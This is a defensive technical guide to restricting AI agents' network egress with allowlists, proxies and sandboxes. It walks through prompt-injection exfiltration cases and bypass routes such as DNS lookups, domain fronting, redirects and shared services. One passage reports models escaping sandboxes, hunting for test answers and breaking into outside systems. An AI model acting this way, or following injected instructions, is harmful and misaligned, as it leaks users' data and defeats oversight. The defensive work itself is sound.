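# Endpoint allowlists for AI agents: preventing data exfiltration and managing trusted third parties

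## How data leaves an AI agent and what an allowlist is meant to stop

An endpoint allowlist is a list of the network destinations an AI agent may contact, enforced by a mechanism that blocks all others. Each destination, or endpoint, is identified by its host name (such as github.com) and sometimes also by a path on that host or the account in use. Organisations use these lists mainly to prevent exfiltration, the movement of data to a party who should not have it. Network administrators were filtering egress, the traffic that leaves an environment, long before language models existed, but the program behind the filter is now an AI agent.

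An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, read files, fetch pages and call services. A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code to find out which servers it contacts and what it sends them. An agent, however, decides on its commands as it works, based on the text it has been given, some of which comes from strangers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes the risk to a basic property of language models. They follow instructions in the text they process, but cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from anyone else's, because everything reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection for the attack that exploits this, which requires no stolen password or bug in the agent's code. An attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, and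 the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

### One leak from start to finish

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, includes an example. A developer gives Codex a link to an issue, which is a bug report on a code-hosting site, and asks for a fix. Codex fetches the report, which looks ordinary. It describes an error in a script and contains a request to run the script and supply the output. But the script sends the latest commit, the most recent recorded change to the code, to an outside server. Codex runs the script to reproduce the bug, and the attacker gets the data.

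The agent had permission to take every step in this sequence. It read an issue, ran a command and made a web request. The loss in OpenAI's example is small, but the request that sent a commit could have sent a password file just as easily.

An allowlist would have worked only at the last step, when the script tries to contact a host that isn't on the list. The connection would fail and the commit would stay in the repository. The allowlist would not have kept the poisoned report out, because the report came from the code host, which a coding agent has to reach. It also would not have made Codex less likely to act on what it read.

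OpenAI turns internet access off by default while the agent is working, although the setup scripts that run beforehand have full access. A customer who turns it on can restrict the agent to listed domains, and can also restrict it to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which request things from a server, while blocking POST and the other methods that submit or change data. Restricting methods would have stopped this leak, since the script used POST, but a GET request can also leak data if an attacker has the agent write the data into the address. Willison counts loading an image, and even giving the user a link to click, as possible ways for data to leave. A filter around the agent's environment can't catch the request from a clicked link, because the user's own browser makes it.

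### The lethal trifecta

The Codex example has the three features that Willison calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

If an agent can read private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out, an attacker can easily trick it into handing over what it can read. Removing any one of these abilities stops this attack. For example, an agent that reads strangers' email but can't send data out may well be fooled, but it has no way to pass the data to the attacker.

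An allowlist restricts an agent's external communication. This is usually the most practical place to act because people are reluctant to give up the agent's access to private data, which is often why they installed it, or its exposure to untrusted content, which comes with any inbox, web page or public repository. Vendors have mostly taken the same approach. Willison lists seventeen reported cases of this kind of weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data escaped.

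Willison's advice to people who assemble their own tools is stricter. He tells them to avoid the combination entirely. These people typically use connectors, which are packaged links between an agent and an outside service, many of them built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A single connector can supply the whole trifecta. GitHub's official connector could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) containing the private material. An allowlist that includes GitHub would not prevent this. An allowlist limits external communication but doesn't end it, and how much safety it adds depends on which hosts it still permits.

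### Misuse, misbehaviour and attack

Prompt injection is the best-known cause of leaks but not the only one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) sorts the security risks of agents into three sources. The first is user misuse, in which the person directing the agent tells it to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The second is model misbehaviour, which is harmful action that nobody asked for. The third is external attackers, who use prompt injection as well as conventional attacks on the software around the model.

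Anthropic reports having seen Claude models misbehave by escaping a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) to finish a task, and by searching a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It finds that better models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down. More serious cases followed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents are a reason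 to limit what an agent can reach, though OpenAI's also shows that a limit can fail if the software imposing it has a flaw.

A network rule applies to all three sources because it checks where a request is going, whether a careless employee, a misguided model or a planted instruction caused it. An egress proxy usually enforces the rule. This is a program outside the agent's environment that the agent's traffic must pass through, and it compares the destination of each request with the allowlist.

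Defences inside the model generally depend on intent. They look for instructions that the user did not give, so they have little to detect when the user did give them, as happened when a tester at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste in a malicious prompt. Asking a human to approve each action is also a weak defence, because people stop checking carefully. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox that denies network access by default and lets the agent work inside it largely without interruption, which cut the number of requests by 84%. A firm boundary can therefore replace much of the human supervision that was not working well.

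An allowlist covers only harm that crosses the network. An agent can delete the wrong files without an outside connection, and a user who can edit the allowlist can misuse that power.

### Default deny

Under default deny, the proxy blocks all traffic unless an entry permits it. A blocklist instead names forbidden destinations and lets everything else through. The two differ a great deal in practice because someone has to know which destinations to permit under default deny and which to forbid with a blocklist.

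Whoever writes a blocklist has to anticipate where an attacker will collect the data. The attacker can set up a new server under a name that isn't on any list, or use a legitimate service. The address in OpenAI's example belongs to a public service that developers use to test web requests, and few people would think to block it. An allowlist is easier to write because it only requires working out which endpoints the agent needs, a finite set that depends on the writer's own work.

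Omissions are also easier to notice in an allowlist than in a blocklist. A missing allowlist entry makes a download fail and stops the task, so the developer complains, whereas people may never notice data leaving through a gap in a blocklist. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error", and offers a preset list of 71 domains that software projects commonly need.

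An allowlist is better than a blocklist only for destinations that are not on the allowlist. A mistaken entry fails as silently as a gap in a blocklist, and a preset with 71 entries could easily contain one.

### Why a resistant model is not enough

Developers have made real progress in training models to ignore injected instructions, so one might wonder whether the network rule is worth the trouble. Much of the published evidence comes from tests by Gray Swan, a security firm, which measure how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The table gives results for four Claude models. Those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's account of May 2026, and those for the two newer models from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September.

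| Model | Gray Swan test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | – | – | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

The rows do not form a single series, because the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is a newer test. It grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who come from Gray Swan, several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Still, the direction is fairly clear. Other developers' models did worse on the newer benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the strongest of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between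 24% and 53% of the time against most of them.

Even a 0.1% success rate is worrying when attempts cost nothing. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that summarises its inbox has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect about one success, and doesn't need to care whose inbox it is. Persistence also helps. In the figures for Opus 4.7, an attacker who can adapt and try a hundred times is about fifty times as likely to succeed as one who tries once. Willison objected on similar grounds to products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security.

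How well a model resists browser-based prompt injection depends on which attacks are tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. When Anthropic later tried a different set of browser attacks on the same model without additional safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios. With the company's strongest safeguards turned on, none succeeded.

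Coding agents did much worse against an attacker that learns. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions lowered these rates to 18.21% and 12.80%. Even with the probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic regards this test as highly permissive, which is fair because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios it faced, whereas a real attacker does not know the target's setup and risks detection with each try. The rates therefore don't predict how often real attacks would succeed, but they show that the worst case can be much worse than a good score on a fixed set of attacks suggests.

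In the same test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, an older model that receives some requests diverted by a safety classifier. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An operator who chooses a model for its resistance to attacks may therefore unknowingly rely on another model's resistance for some requests.

Newer models also don't improve in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported, but describes it as more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, includes advice for cases where the model follows instructions in text a user has pasted. OpenAI's results are also uneven. TechRepublic's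 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates for injections typed directly into a chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which is how they reach an agent. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's resistance to malicious instructions is probabilistic, so an agent also benefits from an allowlist, which, when working, refuses an unlisted host every time. The model's resistance still matters because it is the main protection when an instruction points to a destination that the list permits.

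### What decides the control's worth

How much an allowlist protects depends first on what each entry permits. A host name can belong to a shared service where anyone can open an account, so an entry that lets the agent send data to the organisation's account may also let it send data to an attacker's. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher showed that files could leave one of its products through the company's own approved address. It now treats each entry as permission for everything the agent can do at that host.

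An allowlist also needs upkeep, because agents take on new tasks that require new destinations. Somebody has to decide on each request, and a team that tires of broken downloads will be tempted to approve whole domains or turn the filter off. A list that takes little work to maintain may be far too broad.

A trusted third party is an outside organisation whose endpoint, software or connector the agent has permission to use. Attackers can break into that organisation, and a hosted tool can change its behaviour at any time after the customer approves it. The host name stays the same in both cases, so a proxy that checks only host names will keep letting the traffic through.

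## Deciding where the allowlist is enforced

An operator can enforce the allowlist at any stage of contacting a server, and each stage exposes a different part of the destination, such as its host name or IP address. Suppose a coding agent runs a command to download the file at https://packages.example.com/tools/latest. The machine looks up the host name, connects to an IP address, negotiates an encrypted connection and only then sends the request for the file. If the traffic goes through a proxy, the program first asks the proxy to connect on its behalf.

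### The name lookup

The machine queries a resolver, which is a server in the Domain Name System (DNS), for the IP address of packages.example.com. A resolver that answers only for listed names is about the easiest allowlist to deploy, since it needs no decryption and no changes to the agent's programs. It receives the host name but not the path, and it can't control what the program does next. A program that already has an IP address can skip the lookup, and a program can also send its lookups to another resolver inside an encrypted connection, so a filtering resolver needs a firewall as well.

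DNS lookups can also carry data out. When a resolver has no cached answer, it forwards the query to a server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker who owns a domain can read any data the agent includes in the name it looks up. The agent never has to connect to the attacker's server. *Claude Code*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes a vulnerability that let an attacker use DNS lookups to extract API keys and other secrets from a developer's machine. Anthropic has since fixed it.

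Filters that work by name often leave this route open. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* covers the company's service for Kubernetes, a system that runs software in containers across many machines. Under these policies, a container can still look up any domain, and the filter drops only the traffic that follows. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) offers a sample policy that limits an agent to DNS, an internal gateway and one model endpoint, but it also permits lookups of every name. Anyone adapting that policy should replace the wildcard in its DNS rule with the listed names. Giving the agent no resolver and having a proxy look up each name after approving it is simpler still.

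### The IP address

A firewall can check the destination address and port of every connection without relying on the program. This works for any protocol, including those that proxies handle badly, such as database connections. However, addresses change, so a fixed list soon blocks legitimate traffic or permits an address that now belongs to someone else.

Name-aware network policies handle address changes by learning the current addresses from DNS. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* explains how this works in Cilium, a widely used networking layer for Kubernetes. Cilium intercepts the reply to each DNS lookup and, if the policy allows the name, adds the addresses in the reply to the permitted set. The firewall then checks connections against that set. By default, Cilium keeps at most 50 addresses per name for each container group and discards the oldest unused ones beyond that. Google Cloud's version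 refuses new connections to an address once the DNS record has expired. Either limit can break an application that keeps using old addresses.

The bigger problem is that unrelated services share addresses. Google Cloud warns that permitting compute.googleapis.com also permits other Google APIs, because they all use the same range of addresses. Content delivery networks also serve many customers' sites from shared addresses, so a firewall that enforces a hostname policy only by address may let traffic through to an attacker's site. In Google Cloud, traffic needs to match only one of a name policy or an ordinary network policy, so a forgotten rule that permits a wide range of addresses can make a careful list of names ineffective.

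The expense and setup work depend on the cloud provider. Podala Narasimha found that Microsoft's and Google's Kubernetes services have built-in support for name-aware policies, but Amazon's does not, so its customers have to install Cilium or force traffic through a proxy. Microsoft charges extra for the feature and warns of possible slowdowns above 1,000 requests per second.

### The server name in the handshake

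Once connected, the two machines set up encryption using TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS. The client's opening message normally includes the server name in plain text, because one address can host many sites and the name identifies which one the client is requesting. A firewall can read this name and drop the connection if the name isn't on the list. The firewall can therefore tell apart sites that share an address without having to decrypt anything, but it can't read the path, the method or the account.

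The client supplies the name, though, and can give a false one. With domain fronting, a program gives an allowlisted name in the handshake, then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This works if the same provider hosts both sites and doesn't check that the two names match.

The server name is also becoming harder to read. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) is a new internet standard for hiding it. The client sends an outer message containing the hosting provider's public name and encrypts the real server name inside. An observer can tell which provider the client is contacting but not which of the provider's sites. The standard is meant to hide the name from filters too, since it gives a device that filters on plain text as an example of a passive attacker.

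Under default deny, an encrypted name should usually cause a failed download rather than a leak, because the firewall reads the provider's public name and doesn't find it on the list. If the public name is on the list, the firewall may allow connections to every site behind that provider. Rescorla and colleagues mention that managed networks can disable name encryption by group policy or intercept and decrypt the traffic. Disabling it works only if the client software honours the setting, which is a reasonable assumption for a browser on a company laptop but not for code that an agent has just written or downloaded.

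### The request to the proxy

An egress proxy gets the host name and port from the program's connection request, so it doesn't have to read the name from the handshake. It checks both against the allowlist, looks up the address and relays the encrypted data. Encrypting the handshake doesn't hide the name from the proxy, because the program must include it in the request to get a connection. If the proxy is the only way out, the agent can run without its own DNS resolver, which closes the DNS leak.

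Doing the lookup also lets the proxy check the addresses a name resolves to. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's proxy refuses a listed name that resolves only to local addresses. These include 169.254.169.254, the address of the cloud metadata service, from which programs on a cloud machine can often obtain credentials. Without this check, someone who controlled a listed domain's DNS records could point the agent at the metadata service.

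Codex has a similar check, but it may not always stop DNS rebinding, in which a name resolves to a harmless address during the check and to a private one when the connection opens. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the protection as "best-effort" and recommends additional controls at a lower layer if hostile DNS is a concern. A firewall rule can provide this control by blocking connections to private addresses, whatever the name resolved to during the check.

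A proxy that only relays encrypted data can't inspect it. Anthropic warns that its proxy relies on the host name the client supplies, so domain fronting may still get through. Some programs also don't support proxies. Tools such as curl, npm and git over HTTPS work in Claude Code's sandbox, but plain ssh and most database drivers fail even when the host is on the allowlist. UDP traffic can't leave the sandbox at all, including QUIC, the protocol beneath HTTP/3.

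### The full request after TLS interception

To read the request itself, the proxy has to decrypt it. With TLS interception, the proxy presents its own certificate for packages.example.com, signed by a certificate authority that the operator has configured the agent's environment to trust. The client encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts it, applies the rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. The proxy can then permit GET requests under /tools/ and refuse everything else on that host. It can also detect when the site named in the request differs from the one named when the program opened the connection, and check which account the request uses.

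Interception also lets the operator keep credentials away from the agent, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection can't leak them. Claude Code can give its commands a placeholder instead of a real token, and the proxy swaps in the real one on requests to approved hosts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a related design in the web version of Claude Code, where a separate proxy handles git, the version-control tool. This proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real GitHub credential.

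Interception takes more work to run. Programs look for trusted certificates in different places, so installing a certificate authority once may not be enough. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes OpenShell, a sandbox for AI agents that creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox and sets six environment variables so that common tools trust it. Some servers require the client's own certificate, which an intercepting proxy can't supply. The operator has to turn off interception for these servers and loses the checks that depend on it. The proxy also becomes a more attractive target because it holds all the agent's traffic unencrypted.

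A proxy can decrypt requests without blocking any of them. OpenShell inspects individual requests only if the policy declares a protocol for the endpoint, and even then it defaults to an audit mode that logs violations and forwards the traffic. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to check the rules before switching to enforcement, but if the operator forgets to switch, data can still leave. Claude Code's experimental interception setting is for substituting credentials and adds no content filtering.

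### Redirects

Servers often redirect clients to another address. Suppose packages.example.com redirects the agent's download to files.example.net. The client usually follows the redirect automatically, opening a new connection to files.example.net and sending a new request. A proxy that checks every connection refuses this one if files.example.net isn't on the allowlist.

A check inside the agent's own tool can easily miss a redirect to a host that isn't on the allowlist. If the tool checks only the first URL and passes it to a library that follows redirects, the library will contact the second host without another check and send it any data in the redirect address. Developers can turn off automatic redirects and check each hop, but they have to remember to do so in every tool, whereas they only have to set the rule once in the proxy.

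A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't detect a redirect to another path on the same host, because the redirected request can reuse the existing encrypted connection. This doesn't affect rules that restrict only hosts, but a rule that limits the agent to /tools/ holds only if the proxy decrypts and checks every request. A proxy around the agent can't check redirects that a listed service follows on its own servers.

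### Sandboxes with one way out

A proxy can only filter the traffic it receives. Environment variables can point programs to the proxy, but a program can ignore them, and malicious code is likely to. The sandbox therefore has to remove any other route to the network.

On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace, a separate copy of the system's networking with no connection to the outside network. The command can communicate only with a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. On macOS, a built-in framework blocks connections other than those to the proxy. The list of permitted domains starts empty, and the user normally approves each new host when a command first needs it. A strict setting blocks unlisted hosts without prompting the user.

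In one mode, Claude names the hosts a command needs, and a separate classifier model decides whether to open them for that command alone. This saves the user from answering prompts, but where data may go now depends on a model's judgement, which is the weakness the network rule was supposed to avoid. The strict setting turns this mode off too. The sandbox itself is off by default. If someone turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless another setting makes it stop.

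OpenShell uses a network namespace as well, but its proxy also checks which program is making the connection. Each policy entry pairs endpoints with named programs, and the proxy allows a connection only if both match. An example in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* permits two Python package installers to reach pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. If the agent writes its own script to upload something to either host, the proxy refuses the connection.

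To identify the program, the proxy gets the path of the running file from the operating system kernel and checks which programs launched it. It also records a hash, or fingerprint, of each program the first time it encounters it, and blocks the connection if the file later changes. The hash can't show that the program was trustworthy to begin with. Pairing an endpoint with a program also doesn't help if the program is general-purpose. An entry for curl, a tool for sending web requests, lets an agent compromised by prompt injection send almost anything to that endpoint, and a pattern that matches every program removes the program restriction entirely.

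Podala Narasimha applies the same idea to a whole Kubernetes cluster. The agent's containers can reach the model endpoint and a gateway, but not the rest of the internet or the cluster's control interface. To change something, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which checks both the tool and its arguments. Containers that run the agent's generated code usually get no external access. The design is sensible, but the paper does not measure how well it stops attacks or how much it slows the agent down.

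### Going offline before the agent starts

The cloud version of Codex avoids much of the filtering problem by leaving the work that needs a network to setup scripts and running the agent offline. The scripts install the packages the project needs, and Codex removes the secrets they used before it starts the agent, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. If the customer turns the agent's network access back on, all outbound traffic goes through a proxy.

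This protects well against prompt injection during the task. An agent that follows an injected instruction to send data to an attacker cannot reach the attacker, and the secrets from the setup phase are gone. However, only values that the customer has stored as secrets are removed. Ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so an API key stored as one is still there when the agent starts.

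The risk moves to the setup phase, when code has access to both secrets and the network. Installing packages often runs code written by strangers. Codex can also reuse the resulting container for up to 12 hours, and on business plans it shares the cache among everyone with access to the environment, so a malicious package could affect several people's tasks. Customers should give the setup scripts as few secrets as possible and pin package versions so that the scripts don't install a new release unnoticed.

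When Codex runs on a developer's own machine, commands have no network access by default. One setting turns access on, and a separate setting sends traffic through a filtering proxy. If a developer turns on access without the proxy, the agent has unrestricted access. Turning on only the proxy setting is safe but has no effect, because commands still have no network access.

### Keeping the rule out of the agent's reach

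Podala Narasimha assumes that a successful injection gives the attacker full control of the agent. In that case, an allowlist is useful only if the agent can neither edit nor bypass it, which depends on the agent's access to files as well as to the network. An agent that can write to its own settings can add a host to the list. It can also change a file that another program will later run outside the sandbox, and let that program make the connection. For this reason, Anthropic argues that network isolation and file isolation each require the other.

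Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, even in folders where they can otherwise write, and Codex makes its configuration folder read-only. A project may also come with settings files written by a stranger. If an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory, Claude Code ignores any project settings that would loosen it. Otherwise, some of those settings take effect.

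Convenience settings can open less obvious routes around the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after asking the user. But if the user has a standing rule that approves all curl commands, that rule also approves the retry, and the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. Administrators can disable these retries. Anthropic also warns that giving an agent access to the control socket for Docker, a program for running containers, effectively gives it access to the host machine.

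It also matters who can edit the list. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that administrators can now set the firewall for every repository in an organisation and stop individual repositories from adding entries. By default, the firewall is still configured separately for each repository, so an organisation that wants one list has to change the default.

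Removing an entry from the allowlist may not take effect at once. Google Cloud leaves existing connections open until they close by themselves. OpenShell applies new rules to the next request it inspects, but NVIDIA notes that a policy change doesn't interrupt raw streams already under way. After a suspected leak, shutting down the sandbox is safer than editing the list and waiting. Software can also misapply a valid rule. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that, before a November 2025 update, Claude Code treated a setting to block all traffic as permission for all traffic.

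### Traffic that never reaches the check

GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent is on by default and covers processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that a customer configures, and it works only inside the GitHub Actions environment where the agent runs. The gap for MCP servers affects ordinary users because GitHub configures some of these servers by default. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and advises against treating it as a comprehensive security solution.

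Other agents have similar gaps, so an operator should check each of these routes:

- **Connectors.** Local MCP servers in Claude Code run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A remote server is harder still to control, because a proxy may cover the agent's connection to it but not where the server sends the data next.
- **Setup scripts and hooks.** Setup scripts usually run before the restrictions apply. Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session, run outside Claude Code's sandbox.
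- **Built-in web tools.** Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages follows its own permission rules. The sandbox's domain list doesn't limit it.
- **The user's screen.** The user's own machine fetches the images and links in an agent's answer, so the program that displays the answer needs its own rule against loading images from unlisted hosts, and a warning before it opens an unfamiliar link.
- **Commands outside the sandbox.** These include commands that the user types directly, and tools that the operator has exempted because they don't work inside it.
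- **The model's own connection.** An agent that uses a hosted model has to send it text. Podala Narasimha counts this as a remaining risk, because sensitive material in that text reaches the model provider by design.

When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request. These warnings help users find missing allowlist entries and spot attacks, but traffic that the firewall doesn't cover won't trigger them.

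Operators can close most of the local gaps by putting the boundary around the whole agent instead of its commands. They can run the agent, its local connectors and its hooks in one container or virtual machine whose only outbound connection is through the proxy. Remote connectors and the user's screen remain outside the boundary and need separate controls.

### Choosing a layer

For most coding agents, a sandbox whose only route out is a proxy is a good starting point. It handles changing IP addresses, keeps DNS lookups away from the agent and blocks redirects to unlisted hosts without decrypting traffic. Interception is worth the extra work for hosts where the agent can upload data or anyone can open an account. If the task doesn't need a network, turning it off is simpler and safer than any allowlist.

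| Layer | Most precise rule | What can get past it | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network while the agent works | No destinations at all | Traffic from setup scripts, connectors and the user's screen | Everything needed must be installed first | The task can run on local files |
| Filtering resolver | Host name | Direct connections to an address; lookups sent to other resolvers | Low | As a supplement to a firewall |
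| IP rule or name-aware policy | Address and port | Other sites at the same address; often data in DNS lookups | Addresses that change; sometimes a paid add-on | Databases and other traffic that can't use a proxy |
| Server name in the TLS handshake | Host name | False or encrypted names | Moderate; encrypted names may break connections | Programs that can't use an explicit proxy |
| Proxy connection request | Host name and port, sometimes the program | Domain fronting; anything sent to a listed host | Some tools fail | The default for coding agents |
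| Proxy with TLS interception | Method, path and account | Data inside a permitted request; exempted connections | Certificates, detailed rules and a proxy that holds secrets | Hosts that accept uploads or serve many customers |

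## Choosing endpoints and limiting what each entry permits

With a proxy in place, the operator has to decide which hosts to allow and how much of each host the agent may use. Limiting use within a host matters most for shared services, where an attacker can also have an account.

### From tasks to a draft list

Operators do best to start with the agent's tasks and list what the agent has to fetch and send for each one. An agent that fixes bugs in one repository needs access to its model, that repository and the packages the project depends on. It has little to send besides prompts and code changes.

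The operator then runs those tasks through the proxy in log-only (audit) mode. The log should include the host, port, program and task, plus the method and path if the proxy decrypts traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a network service that attributes each logged request to one sandbox, so an operator can trace an odd destination to a single run. Since the proxy blocks nothing at this stage, the agent should work on test data, with credentials that are easy to revoke.

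*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a fleet of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. As of March 2026, a new machine image logged outbound connections and filtered DNS lookups, and the company planned to add lists of permitted destinations when it moved the fleet to Kubernetes.

A log records what the agent did, which can differ from what it needs. If the agent followed an injected instruction during the recording, the log also includes the attacker's server, so the operator should trace every host back to a task. Agents also choose among sources that would serve equally well. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks behind a fixed list of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. The reference solutions for 36 tasks needed the network. They used 30 domains, only 9 of which were on the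 list. Blocking the other 21 made only one task impossible by itself, because in every other case a solver could get an equivalent file from a permitted host. For example, when agents couldn't reach the main registry for the R programming language, they tried other mirrors until they found the package in a permitted operating-system repository.

A long general-purpose list can therefore miss most of the hosts a set of tasks uses while leaving well over a hundred others open. It seems an operator can also often drop a host from the draft because another one does the same job, although substitutes are easier to find on a list of 205 domains than on a short one.

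The next step is to sort the remaining endpoints into model services, tool and data services, and package registries, because the way to keep the list short differs for each kind.

An agent usually needs one model endpoint. Because that endpoint has to accept large amounts of text, it is a good route for exfiltrating data. The operator should therefore check which account each request uses.

An agent may need only one or two operations on each tool or data service, such as a code host, issue tracker or messaging system. Podala Narasimha puts these services behind the gateway, where separate tool servers hold the credentials, so the agent's allowlist contains the gateway instead of the services. If a sandboxed task needs internet access, the design calls for human approval and a proxy that inspects traffic.

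An allowlist can often omit package registries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a system whose network policy can redirect registry requests to an internal mirror or a selected snapshot. A snapshot is stricter than a mirror that fetches missing packages on demand, because such a mirror still sends the requested package name to the outside registry.

The log will also contain hosts that fit none of these groups, such as those for update checks and usage statistics. The operator can leave them off the allowlist and see whether the tasks still work. The 205-domain list includes Sentry, Datadog and Honeycomb, which collect error reports and measurements from their customers' software. An attacker can also open an account with these services and use it to receive stolen data.

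### Questions for a candidate domain

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a security company, recommends asking about each domain before adding it:

- **Can outsiders register addresses under it?** A customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud can give a virtual machine a name under cloudapp.azure.com and watch what arrives there.
- **Can the agent submit data with an outsider's key?** If a service accepts authenticated uploads, an attacker can put a key in the injected instructions, and the data goes to the account that the key belongs to.
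- **Can outsiders receive data in a space of their own?** Anyone can make a Google Form, and an agent can submit answers to it at docs.google.com.
- **Who controls the domain?** PromptArmor would keep a little-known individual's website off the list of any agent that handles sensitive data.

Of these questions, people tend to ask the one about control, and a company like Google easily satisfies it. But Google's reputation doesn't protect data submitted to a form that a stranger owns. If the answer to any of the other questions is yes, the host is a shared service, and the operator should either narrow the entry or leave it out.

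Shared services can also carry an attacker's instructions to the agent, as the code host did with the poisoned bug report. PromptArmor points out that an attacker can use GitHub to keep sending new instructions to an agent that is already hijacked.

A host may offer hundreds of functions, so answering these questions properly means searching its documentation for anything that stores, forwards or displays what a client sends. Comment fields, forms and webhooks (addresses that accept messages from other programs) are easier to miss than uploads.

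### Two real lists

OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex had 71 entries in May 2026. Most are sources of software, such as Linux distributions, package registries and container registries, but the preset also includes github.com, google.com and azure.com. By a conservative count, twenty of the entries are for services where an outsider can open an account and publish something.

The risk depends partly on how the product matches domain names. Entries such as githubusercontent.com and pythonhosted.org are of little use unless they also cover subdomains, because the files are on hosts such as files.pythonhosted.org. If the entries azure.com and google.com also cover subdomains, they permit connections to any virtual machine that an attacker rents under azure.com and to every Google Form. Davidovich and colleagues specify that a plain entry on their list permits only that exact host,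 while a wildcard permits its subdomains. Their list still contains \*.amazonaws.com, under which any Amazon cloud customer can create a storage address.

The preset is reasonable for an agent that works on public code and has no access to secrets. For private code, an empty list, which OpenAI also offers, is a better starting point. A Python project that installs ordinary packages may need only pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org.

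Maiti instead gives each role its own list. The last column of the table shows PromptArmor's questions applied to the entries.

| Role | Permitted destinations | Where data could go |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | api.anthropic.com, api.github.com, api.linear.app | Another customer's Anthropic account; a public GitHub repository; another company's workspace in Linear, an issue tracker |
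| Operations | api.anthropic.com, hooks.slack.com, api.telegram.org | Another customer's Anthropic account; another company's Slack workspace; a stranger's Telegram chat |
| Security audit | api.anthropic.com, the fleet's own machines, the cloud metadata service | Another customer's Anthropic account |

These lists are far better than the preset in that a hijacked operations agent can't reach GitHub at all, and someone can study three entries closely in an afternoon. But every public host in the table is a shared service. For example, hooks.slack.com serves the webhooks of every Slack workspace, so Maiti isn't quite right that the policy keeps an agent from reaching arbitrary webhook addresses whatever instructions it receives. The audit agent's access to the metadata service is also worth reviewing, because that service is a common source of cloud credentials.

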